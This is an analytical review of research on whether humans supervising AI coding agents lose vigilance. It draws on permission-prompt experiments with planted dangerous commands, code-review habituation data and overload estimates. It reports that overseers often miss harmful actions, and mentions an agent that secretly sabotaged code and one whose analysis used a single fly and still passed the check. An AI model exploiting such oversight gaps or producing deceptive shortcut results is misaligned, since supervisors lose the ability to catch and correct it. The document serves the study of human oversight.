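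In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers working with a coding agent for up to two and a quarter hours. They measured the time spent monitoring the agent separately from the time spent reviewing its changes, but caution that neither measure shows whether a developer understood what was on the screen. One developer passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution afterwards.

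### More output than anyone can read

The largest study of this work across a company is *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), from the company that makes the Claude models. It reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. That ratio covers only agents that employees direct, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. Agents first worked more hours than employees in March, by a count that also included fully autonomous agents. The August ratio for all agents would therefore have been higher than six to one.

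*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. Unlike a radar display, an agent that has stopped to ask a question waits for its operator, and the question stays on the screen, which should protect against a vigilance decrement. But the waiting also means that people have more requests than they can deal with promptly, which gives them a reason to answer quickly.

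A supervisor cannot easily tell from the agents' requests which to answer first. An engineer quoted in Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box in the same tone as for help with a bleeding finger. If every request sounds equally urgent, the supervisor has to examine each one to learn which ones matter.

Hochstein also gives the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read everything their agents produce in a week:

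| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, and an engineer who spent 40 of them reading would get through about 9 percent of the output. To finish it in that time, they would have to read 2,650 words a minute, more than ten times the 250 assumed in the estimate. Most people read code more slowly than prose, so reading everything could take even longer. But an engineer doesn't need to read everything an agent writes to supervise it well, and by choosing well what to read, they could catch far more than 9 percent of the serious mistakes.

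Employees have responded partly by managing their agents. They build tools to see what the agents are doing, monitor chains of agents and set some agents to review others. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10 to 22 percent, and it reached 29 percent in the infrastructure department. Anthropic is not a typical employer, since it sells these agents and has unusually good access to them. Its engineers show what supervision becomes when a company uses agents as heavily as it can, and other companies may never use them that much.

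Anthropic found that in its internal use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, average interventions per session had already fallen from 5.4 to 3.3 over an earlier five-month period. Fewer of the remaining interventions may happen during the run itself. Users still average 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to Anthropic, which is plenty of time to form habits and build trust through short encounters without ever keeping a long watch.

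### Mistakes that look like correct work

Some mistakes would get past a supervisor who had unlimited time and never lost concentration. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe several from a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. Passi also worked on the interviews with the 17 developers, so the two accounts aren't fully independent. The laboratory's team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching continuously.

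One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average those figures across the group. It produced a tidy file with values close enough to the right answer to pass. When the team reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group average.

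A person who checked only the final numbers couldn't have caught this, however alert they were. In signal detection terms, d′ for that check was close to zero, because the faulty run's numbers looked the same as a sound run's. A looser response criterion would only have made the person reject more good results. The team caught the mistake by looking at different evidence.

In the second case, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving through the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked a graph of the front legs, because a walking fly's left and right legs should alternate. If they don't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. But Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The code then runs without errors and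 the graph still shows the legs alternating, although each label may describe the wrong moment.

Detailed logs don't solve the problem on their own. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces within the country are farthest apart from west to east. Even for this simple question, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 29 minutes, long enough for attention to slip.

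The laboratory had good reason to look for hidden shortcuts because it was studying whether agents follow acceptable methods. Someone who only wants the analysis finished is less likely to retrace the steps behind a plausible answer. The fieldwork covers one team's tasks and doesn't report how often such errors occurred, so it can't show what share of missed mistakes they account for.

### Absence, overload and poor evidence

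A supervisor can detect a harmful action only if they look at it in time, the screen reveals the harm, and they recognise it. Let *a* be the share of harmful actions that the supervisor looks at while they can still act, *e* the share of those where the screen reveals the harm, and *h* the hit rate when both conditions hold. The overall hit rate is then *a* × *e* × *h*.

In a laboratory vigilance task, the participant sits in front of the display and the signal is visible to anyone who attends. Nearly all of the change in detection therefore comes from how often the participant recognizes a signal that is in plain view. Suppose instead that a supervisor looks at 30 percent of an agent's harmful actions in time, and that the evidence is good enough to recognize the harm in 70 percent of those. If the share of these recognizable cases that the supervisor catches falls from 85 to 70 percent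 over an afternoon, the overall hit rate falls from about 18 to 15 percent. Preventing the whole decline would catch about three more harmful actions in every hundred. If the supervisor looked at twice as many actions and still caught 85 percent of the recognizable cases, the overall hit rate would be about 36 percent.

These numbers are invented, and a supervisor who answers every prompt carefully would have a much higher *a*. Still, they show why vigilance theory can be right about human attention and yet explain only a small part of what goes wrong with agents. People can miss an agent's errors without any loss of vigilance. A developer who left the agent running overnight was absent, an engineer with 424 hours of output had more to read than time allowed, and the biologists' final numbers were poor evidence.

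A long watch can also cause absence. A supervisor may begin by following every action, get bored after twenty minutes and open their email, much as laboratory participants sometimes turned to the video about magic. If *a* falls for this reason, the loss is part of the vigilance decrement, but not if the supervisor always meant to leave or has stopped watching over several months because the agent is usually right.

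Researchers could separate these causes by recording when supervisors look at the agent, what the screen shows, how many actions they have to judge and which mistakes they miss. Misses from absence should cluster when the supervisor is elsewhere. Misses from overload should increase with the amount of output, even early in a session. If the evidence is poor, a fresh and equally expert reviewer should miss the same mistakes. If the cause is a vigilance decrement, misses should become more common the longer the supervisor watches, even when the workload and the quality of the evidence stay the same, and less common after a break.

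Permission prompts offer the best chance of measuring that rise, because the supervisor has to answer every one. An answer doesn't prove that the supervisor read the command, but the researcher at least knows what was on the screen and when the answer came.

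## Does detection fall during a session with a coding agent?

Detection seems to fall during a session with a coding agent, but nobody has shown that the cause is a vigilance decrement. The main evidence is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. Testers who met a dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who met one after 50 or more prompts.

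### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check of each action. Anthropic wanted to know whether the check was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

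Just 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also compared the two case by case:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers were less likely to catch the dangerous commands that the check missed. They refused about 15 percent of the commands it blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If they had reviewed everything the check allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, though more attentive reviewers might have raised it further.

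The check blocked about the same share of commands however long the session had lasted, whereas the testers got worse. Their refusal rate fell from 17 to 5 percent, a relative drop of about 70 percent, far more than the loss of an eighth in the best of the clock-style laboratory curves. Their miss rate rose from 83 to 95 percent, a relative increase of only about a seventh, because it was so high to begin with.

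### Approvals in ordinary use

Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this. If one proposed command in a thousand is dangerous, a supervisor who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9 percent. A supervisor who approves 97 percent refuses 30 in a thousand, most of them presumably for other reasons, such as an agent wasting time on the wrong file.

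The 97 percent also leaves out people who don't see the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic infers that people look at plans more closely. That may be true, but users also have more reasons to reject a plan, because a safe plan may still not be what they wanted. Comparing the attention that people give to plans and commands would require knowing how many of each deserved rejection. The difference still suggests that users haven't fallen into a general habit of approving whatever the agent presents.

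Software practitioners describe themselves as fairly careful. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). About three quarters said they take more care when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If the testers had behaved like this, far more than 14 percent of them should have refused a clearly dangerous command. Either the testers were less careful than the people surveyed, or people overestimate how carefully they read.

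### Different people early and late

Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment couldn't measure whether any individual got worse. The 17 and 5 percent figures come from different people, and the late group may have been less careful from the start.

This could happen if the testers who read least answered the most prompts. Someone who clicks "yes" immediately gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads each one, so they are more likely to be past the fiftieth when the dangerous command appears. Anthropic says the command came "partway through each session", but not whether its position was random or whether everyone worked for the same length of time.

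The sorting would have to be strong to produce the whole difference. Suppose careful testers refuse 30 percent of dangerous commands and hurried ones refuse 2 percent, and neither rate changes during the session. For the overall rate to fall from 17 to 5 percent, careful testers would have to make up 54 percent of the early group and only 11 percent of the late one. Differences in clicking speed alone seem unlikely to change the mix that much, although weaker sorting could account for part of the decline.

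The late commands may also have differed from the early ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people's willingness to refuse an agent varies greatly with what it proposes. In one group, 34 people without software backgrounds had to approve or refuse every action of a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Only 12 percent of the group refused to let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but 79 percent refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Differences of this size could easily produce a drop from 17 to 5 percent if the late commands happened to look more innocent.

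The automated check's block rate stayed flat, so the late commands were no harder for the software to recognise. They may still have been harder for people, but this seems unlikely to explain much, because the check and the testers tended to miss the same commands.

The precision of the 5 percent is also unclear, because Anthropic doesn't give the size of the late group. The overall rate of 13.6 percent suggests that the group had at most about 300 people, assuming that nobody else did better than the early group. With 300 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent. With 60, the 5 percent would represent three refusals, and the plausible range would be 1 to 14 percent.

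Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets customers leave its agents working for longer. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose what to measure and which results to publish. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change with some reservations in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post named after Anthropic's. He agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but noted that the check still let 11 percent of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting planted instructions. Anthropic updated its own post in October but did not add the size of the late group or any detail about the position of the dangerous command.

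### Fifty prompts in how many minutes?

A vigilance decrement is a decline in detection with time on watch, but Anthropic counted prompts. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something every ten seconds. At that pace, a supervisor answers 50 prompts in about eight minutes, compared with most of an hour at one prompt a minute. Laboratory studies have found vigilance decrements over both periods, but the number of prompts might matter more than the time.

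Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly without consequence. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which repeated exposure to browser warnings reduced people's attention to them. A developer who has clicked "yes" 50 times may stop seeing the prompt as a question. One who had spent the same time watching the agent without prompts might be bored, but wouldn't have acquired that habit.

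Fifty harmless prompts also give people reason to trust the agent, so the fall in refusals could come from trust, repetition or time on watch.

### What the missing false alarms could show

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that false-alarm rate, there is no way to tell whether people in the late group were worse at recognising danger or less willing to refuse anything. The difference can be worked through with invented figures. Suppose the early group refused 3 percent of harmless commands:

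| Group | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, if false alarms stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, if false alarms fall sharply | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Late, if fewer testers read the prompts | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

If false alarms stay at 3 percent, sensitivity drops sharply, and people in the late group can barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. The criterion, c, also appears to rise, but only because it is measured from the midpoint between the two evidence curves, and that midpoint has moved. If false alarms fall to 0.5 percent, sensitivity doesn't change, and the late group recognises danger as well as the early group but is more reluctant to refuse.

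The last row assumes that 70 percent fewer testers read the prompts late in a session than early on, but that those who do read them perform just as well. Refusals of dangerous and harmless commands then both fall by 70 percent. The calculated sensitivity drops a little and the criterion rises a lot, even though the performance of the testers who are still reading hasn't changed.

All of these false-alarm rates are illustrative. The 3 percent matches the share of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary use, but some of those refusals are justified, and those users aren't the people Anthropic tested. In Yan's study, which measured false alarms, people who judged every action refused 5.9 percent of the actions the task required and 59.6 percent of those that went beyond it, for a d′ of about 1.81. That is nearly twice the illustrative figure for Anthropic's early group, even though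 Yan's participants weren't programmers and many of the actions were debatable rather than dangerous.

Yan's sessions differed in ways that probably helped participants detect overreach. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the participants had just answered questions about which actions they would allow. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. Overreach made up 39 percent of the actions, and people report signals more readily when they are common. The whole session, including questionnaires, took about 11 minutes, and Yan doesn't report whether refusals changed during that time.

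The most likely explanation for Anthropic's figures is that many of the testers weren't reading the commands. The commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous, and a competent person who read one should usually recognise the danger. This explanation is consistent with recent laboratory experiments, in which a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses appeared to account for most of the vigilance decrement. But some testers may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway because they were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose.

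### Most of the misses were not part of the decline

Even if the whole fall in refusals was a vigilance decrement, it would explain only about 36 of the 910 misses, or one in 25. If every tester had refused at the early rate of 17 percent, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143.

A vigilance decrement is a fall in detection from a higher starting level. Participants in the clock test caught most of the double jumps at first, so it made sense to ask how much their detection had fallen an hour later. When 83 percent of people approve a dangerous command early in a session, explaining why they never noticed the danger is more pressing than measuring a later decline.

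"Early" is imprecise, though. The testers may have read their first three prompts closely and given up by the tenth, before most of the early group met its dangerous command. A decline that fast would look like low detection from the start. In Yan's study, the people who judged every action refused well over half of the overreach within their first 18 prompts, so people can read prompts at the beginning, at least when they have reason to expect trouble. Ruling out a fast decline among coders would require testing how they respond to the first few prompts of a session.

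In *Coding With "Enemy"*, 94 percent of developers failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged the code, but we can't tell from this overall figure whether detection fell during the session.

### Developers who checked and still missed the fault

People reviewing finished code have more time and better evidence than people answering a permission prompt, but many still miss faults. *Looks Fine to Me* also reports an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each of them used a coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent fault and one that visibly failed, in an order that varied from person to person. Participants could hand over a solution only if it passed automatic tests, and the ones with silent faults did. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality.

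People readily noticed the visible failures because a failed test and a comment marked them. They fixed only 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent faults that had a usable result.

People did something beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so lack of effort doesn't explain most of these misses. However, their extra checks often couldn't reveal the fault. One task was to add up members' charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. In 35 cases, people produced evidence that could expose the fault, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

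Programmers with more skill also fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but a lack of programming skill is a cause of misses separate from time on watch. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

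People who missed a fault were usually confident that they hadn't, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of missed cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, as long as the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Among the 16 people who caught one silent fault and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was almost a point higher for the fault they caught. People also took longer when they caught a fault, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 when they missed one.

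Eye tracking and heart monitoring helped little. Across all participants, people who caught a fault moved their eyes from point to point less often than those who missed one. But when the researchers compared each person's hits with their own misses, the pattern for one of the main measures reversed. If this result holds more widely, a system that judged a supervisor's attention from eye movements would make many mistakes.

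### Detection rose in the second round

People in this experiment caught more silent faults in the second round (18 of 35, or 51 percent) than in the first (10 of 36, or 28 percent). If supervising an agent had produced a strong vigilance decrement, they should have caught fewer. The improvement remained after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each task, which varied greatly. The share of people who caught a fault ranged from 8 percent for the hardest to 75 percent for the easiest.

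The increase came mainly from better checking. People did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but they recognised the fault in 31 percent of cases in the first round and 54 percent in the second. Detection improved even though their physiological arousal fell gradually over the session, probably as they settled in.

This doesn't show that supervising agents is free of the decrement. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had expected to pass all three but failed one, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Feedback helped on the clock test too. Here, either feedback or practice with the tasks could have raised detection and hidden a loss of attention. The participants also set their own pace and started a new task every few minutes, so they weren't keeping an unbroken watch.

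The order of the tasks may have had a short-term effect on detection. Overall, people caught about 40 percent of silent faults, whether or not they had seen a visible failure earlier in the round. But they caught 12 of 24 when the silent fault came immediately after the visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between.

If this difference is real, a single success was enough to undo the extra care that a failure had prompted. That fits automation complacency better than a vigilance decrement, because the intervening task gave people new evidence that the agent was reliable, not just a few more minutes of work. The evidence is weak because the 11 cases come from only six people and some of the tasks differed between the two orders. The difference remained after a correction for task difficulty, but the researchers call it only suggestive.

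### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether supervisors show a vigilance decrement, researchers would need to plant several dangerous commands at random times in each person's session and also record the answers to harmless commands. *Looks Fine to Me* had only two silent faults per person, and Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, and suggests tracking whether people disagree with the agent less over time. Tracking disagreement wouldn't be enough by itself, because disagreement could fall as people learned that the agent was usually right. Combined with planted errors, it would provide the missing false-alarm rate.

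Yan's study is a useful model for parts of an experiment on vigilance. The 34 people who decided on every action each judged seven overreach actions and 11 required ones, and Yan used two orders to keep the overreach from clustering at the end. Yan also registered the planned analyses before collecting the main data. However, a vigilance experiment would need much longer sessions and far fewer dangerous actions.

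Suppose 200 developers each supervise a coding agent for two hours, working on copies of projects they care about. The dangerous commands never run, as in Anthropic's experiment. Everyone stays for the full two hours, so hurried people can't make up a larger share of the late data. Half of the developers see a prompt every 20 seconds and the other half see one every minute. After an hour, the fast group has answered 180 prompts and the slow group 60.

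About one prompt in 40 would contain a planted error in both groups. The 200 people would together see 400 planted errors in each 40-minute period. If they refused 5 percent of these instead of 17 percent, refusals would drop from 68 to 20, which is far too large a difference to be chance. They would also answer nearly 16,000 prompts with harmless commands in each period. If false alarms fell from 3 to 0.5 percent, the count would drop from nearly 480 to about 80, and the researchers could easily tell a stricter criterion for refusing from a loss of sensitivity. Anthropic may already be able to compare false alarms, if the vendor kept the testers' answers to ordinary prompts.

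Comparing the two speeds would help separate the effect of time from that of repetition. If refusals depend on the number of prompts, the slow group should take three times as long to reach the same low level. If they depend on elapsed time, refusals should decline at the same rate in both groups. An earlier decline in the fast group wouldn't prove that the number of prompts was the cause, though, because a high event rate can itself make a vigilance decrement steeper.

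To help resolve this, half of each group could take a half-hour break after the first hour, as in the clock test, while the others kept working. Rest should restore attention lost during the session, but it shouldn't make people forget that the agent has been safe so far. The researchers could also change how the prompt looks for some people without giving them a break. If refusals recovered, habituation to the familiar prompt would be a better explanation than fatigue or boredom.

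The researchers should plant both obvious and subtle commands, so that they can tell lapses of attention from difficult judgements. Each command should appear early for some people and late for others. A few people should see one within their first five prompts, which would show whether developers start out attentive and lose interest within minutes.

The hardest thing to control is what people learn from the planted errors. Someone who catches one will probably trust the agent less and look harder for the next, as some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did after a failure. At a refusal rate of 17 percent, nearly three quarters of people would catch none or only one of six planted errors, so this extra caution might not affect many of them. The researchers could also have the agent try another approach after every refusal, so that nobody learned which commands had been planted. They should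 then analyse separately the people who had not yet refused a planted command, since they had no such warning. The strongest evidence for a vigilance decrement would be a fall in that group's refusals that tracked elapsed time more closely than the number of prompts and disappeared after the break.

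## Does scrutiny of coding agents fall over weeks and months?

People who work with coding agents for months tend to approve more of what the agents do, and some also comment on it less. This isn't a vigilance decrement, which builds up during a single watch and fades with rest, because the change develops over months in which people sleep every night.

In a company's records, a decline in attention within each session can look like a decline over months. If a developer's sessions with an agent grow from one hour in March to three hours in June, and the developer's attention falls during each session, the average for June will be worse even if the first hour is as good as ever. Comparing only the first ten minutes of each session would avoid this confusion. If detection in those minutes gets worse from month to month, time on watch can't be the cause.

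A lasting drop in checking is a mistake if habituation has turned approval into a reflex, but sensible if the agent now makes so few errors that close checking isn't worth the time. People in the complacency experiments checked too little even when the automation missed nearly half of all faults, so a drop in checking doesn't prove that the agent is reliable.

### Approvals on public projects

Agents often submit their code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that people can comment on, approve or send back before it becomes part of the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined how people reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code, over 207 days in 2025. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

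The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. They also sorted the pooled reviews into tenths, from people's first reviews to their latest:

| Measure | Comparison | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the code | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approve the code | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | First and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
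| Comments on specific lines, per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait for a review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The paper also reports that the rate of change requests fell from 11.2 percent in the first half to 5.6 percent in the second, but averaging its figures for each tenth suggests a smaller fall, from about 9 to 7 percent. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

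Reviewers became more lenient toward agents' code but not toward human-written code. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, the approval rate was 30.7 percent for agents' code and 37.8 percent for human-written code. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1 percent, about ten points below the rate for agents' code.

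This comparison uses monthly totals and doesn't follow the same people over time. Only 26 of the agents' reviewers had enough data in both periods to be followed individually. The human-written code may also have changed. If developers handed their routine changes to agents, the work they kept for themselves would have been harder to approve.

### What approvals, comments and waiting times leave out

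Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the data best. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as thoroughly, whereas these reviewers also commented less. The more a reviewer's approvals rose, the more their comments tended to fall (a correlation of −0.56).

This argument is weakened by the fact that comments don't measure inspection. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to question, and better code gives them less to question. Improving agents would therefore produce more approvals, fewer comments and the same correlation, even if reviewers inspected the code just as carefully. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents received updates during the study. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, but code can improve without getting shorter.

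A model was fitted to each reviewer's decisions to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Approvals depended on how many reviews the person had done and hardly at all on the date. But review count and date rise together, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the data gave little basis for separating their effects.

The approval rate is also a share of reviews, not of pull requests, so it can rise when agents need fewer rounds of comments, even if reviewers eventually accept every pull request. A pull request approved after two rounds of comments adds one approval in three reviews, while one approved after a single round adds one in two.

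The 14.5-point rise in approvals between the first and last tenths is less certain than the 6.7-point rise between the first and second halves. Pooling everyone's reviews gives prolific reviewers more weight, and most of the last tenth may come from them. They can't explain the 6.7-point rise, though, because approvals still rose by 6.1 points when each reviewer counted equally.

The longer wait is the hardest figure to interpret because it runs from the opening of the pull request to the review, including nights, meetings and the rest of the reviewer's queue. A reviewer could spend thirty seconds on a change that had waited 13 hours. Yu and colleagues infer that reviewers took longer to begin and then read for less time, but they didn't measure reading time.

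### Fewer comments, but no vaguer

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested whether reviewers' comments became vaguer or more repetitive with experience, as they might if people were reviewing less carefully. In 10,104 comments from the same 400 reviewers, they measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the wording was, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked for action. None of the four measures declined significantly with experience.

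The comments didn't get shorter either, averaging 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. The earlier paper found that reviewers wrote 28 percent fewer words per review. Both results make sense if reviewers wrote fewer comments of the same length and kind.

This is evidence against a general decline in review quality, but it can't rule out habituation. Someone who approves a change without reading it usually leaves no comment, so the remaining comments come from reviews where the reviewer found something to discuss. The paper confirms the rise in approvals, but it isn't an independent replication because it shares data and two authors with the first paper.

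### More reviews, with less in them

Another study of GitHub found the opposite trend. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced pull requests in 2,860 projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12 percent, close to the 14 percent for human-written ones.

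Both trends can be real, because one concerns whether anyone reviews the code and the other concerns what reviewers do during the review. A project might start reviewing every pull request from an agent but approve most of them at a glance.

The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. On average, the person who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of a project's agent pull requests. For human-written pull requests, the author was the only human in the discussion 21.5 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues consider it defensible to treat the agent as either the author or a tool. If it is the author, the person who started it provides an independent check. Treating it as a tool means that person is reviewing their own work, and independent review has become much rarer.

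Comments have also become sparser on code with no visible sign of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared open-source AI projects in early 2024 with the same projects in June 2026. Human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36 percent of the earlier rate on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent on the others. Some of the others probably contained AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect. But regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, and reviewers may comment less per line when they have more to read, regardless of who wrote it.

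The effect of workload is clearer inside a single company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software firm for 28 months. Over that period, AI-written pull requests rose from almost none to about 90 percent of the total, and pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent.

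The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments each month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reviewing and more and more code to review, which could produce this pattern without habituation or trust.

He and colleagues also looked for signs that more poor code was getting through. Reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, became slightly less common as a share of the total. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Over the same period, automated review spread from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests and may have caught what people missed. The researchers conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but neither measure would detect a fault that nobody had noticed yet.

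### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who direct Claude Code themselves. Anthropic measured turns, the periods from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, too short for a watch in Mackworth's sense, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

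Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times.

In Anthropic's interpretation, users target their checks better as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which requires some attention.

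The same figures are also consistent with a decline in checking. Auto-approve removes the prompts that users could refuse, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed.

Most interruptions don't seem to concern danger, either. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic doesn't break these reasons down by experience, so the rise could come largely from people losing patience with a slow agent.

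Counting only interruptions also misses the many corrections users make after the agent has stopped. In real coding sessions analysed in *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2 percent of prompts, mostly by sending a correction once the turn was over.

The experienced users may have been keener on auto-approve from the start. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day. Since the default setting requires approval, some of the change may also be users finding the setting they wanted.

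One result supports the view that people intervene less because they have good reason to trust the agent. While Anthropic's staff intervened less often, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so people would need to check those judgements before relying on them.

### What developers say about becoming less careful

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34 percent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. About 32 percent said they step back once an agent has performed reliably, and 25 percent said their attention to permissions was limited or had declined. But 70 percent said they pay close attention to permissions. Some people may have reported both close attention and a decline, perhaps because they are careful about only some requests.

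The researchers also interviewed 18 practitioners, one of whom gave two reasons for checking less. This person paid less attention after an agent had done well several times, which could be justified trust. They had also worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones, which sounds more like habituation.

Deadlines have a similar effect. Another interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the code and only tested it before release. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns what to allow from past approvals, because a person who keeps clicking "yes" may be tired or in a hurry. People can also become more careful with experience, as one interviewee did after reading horror stories about agents.

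Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Those who allowed agents more independence also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they used no more safeguards than others did. The survey found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it elsewhere, as we would expect if experienced users were targeting their checks better.

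Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the rest, which isn't a significant difference. Of those who knew of past security incidents or bad practices, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. This second gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use might explain both the knowledge and the approvals.

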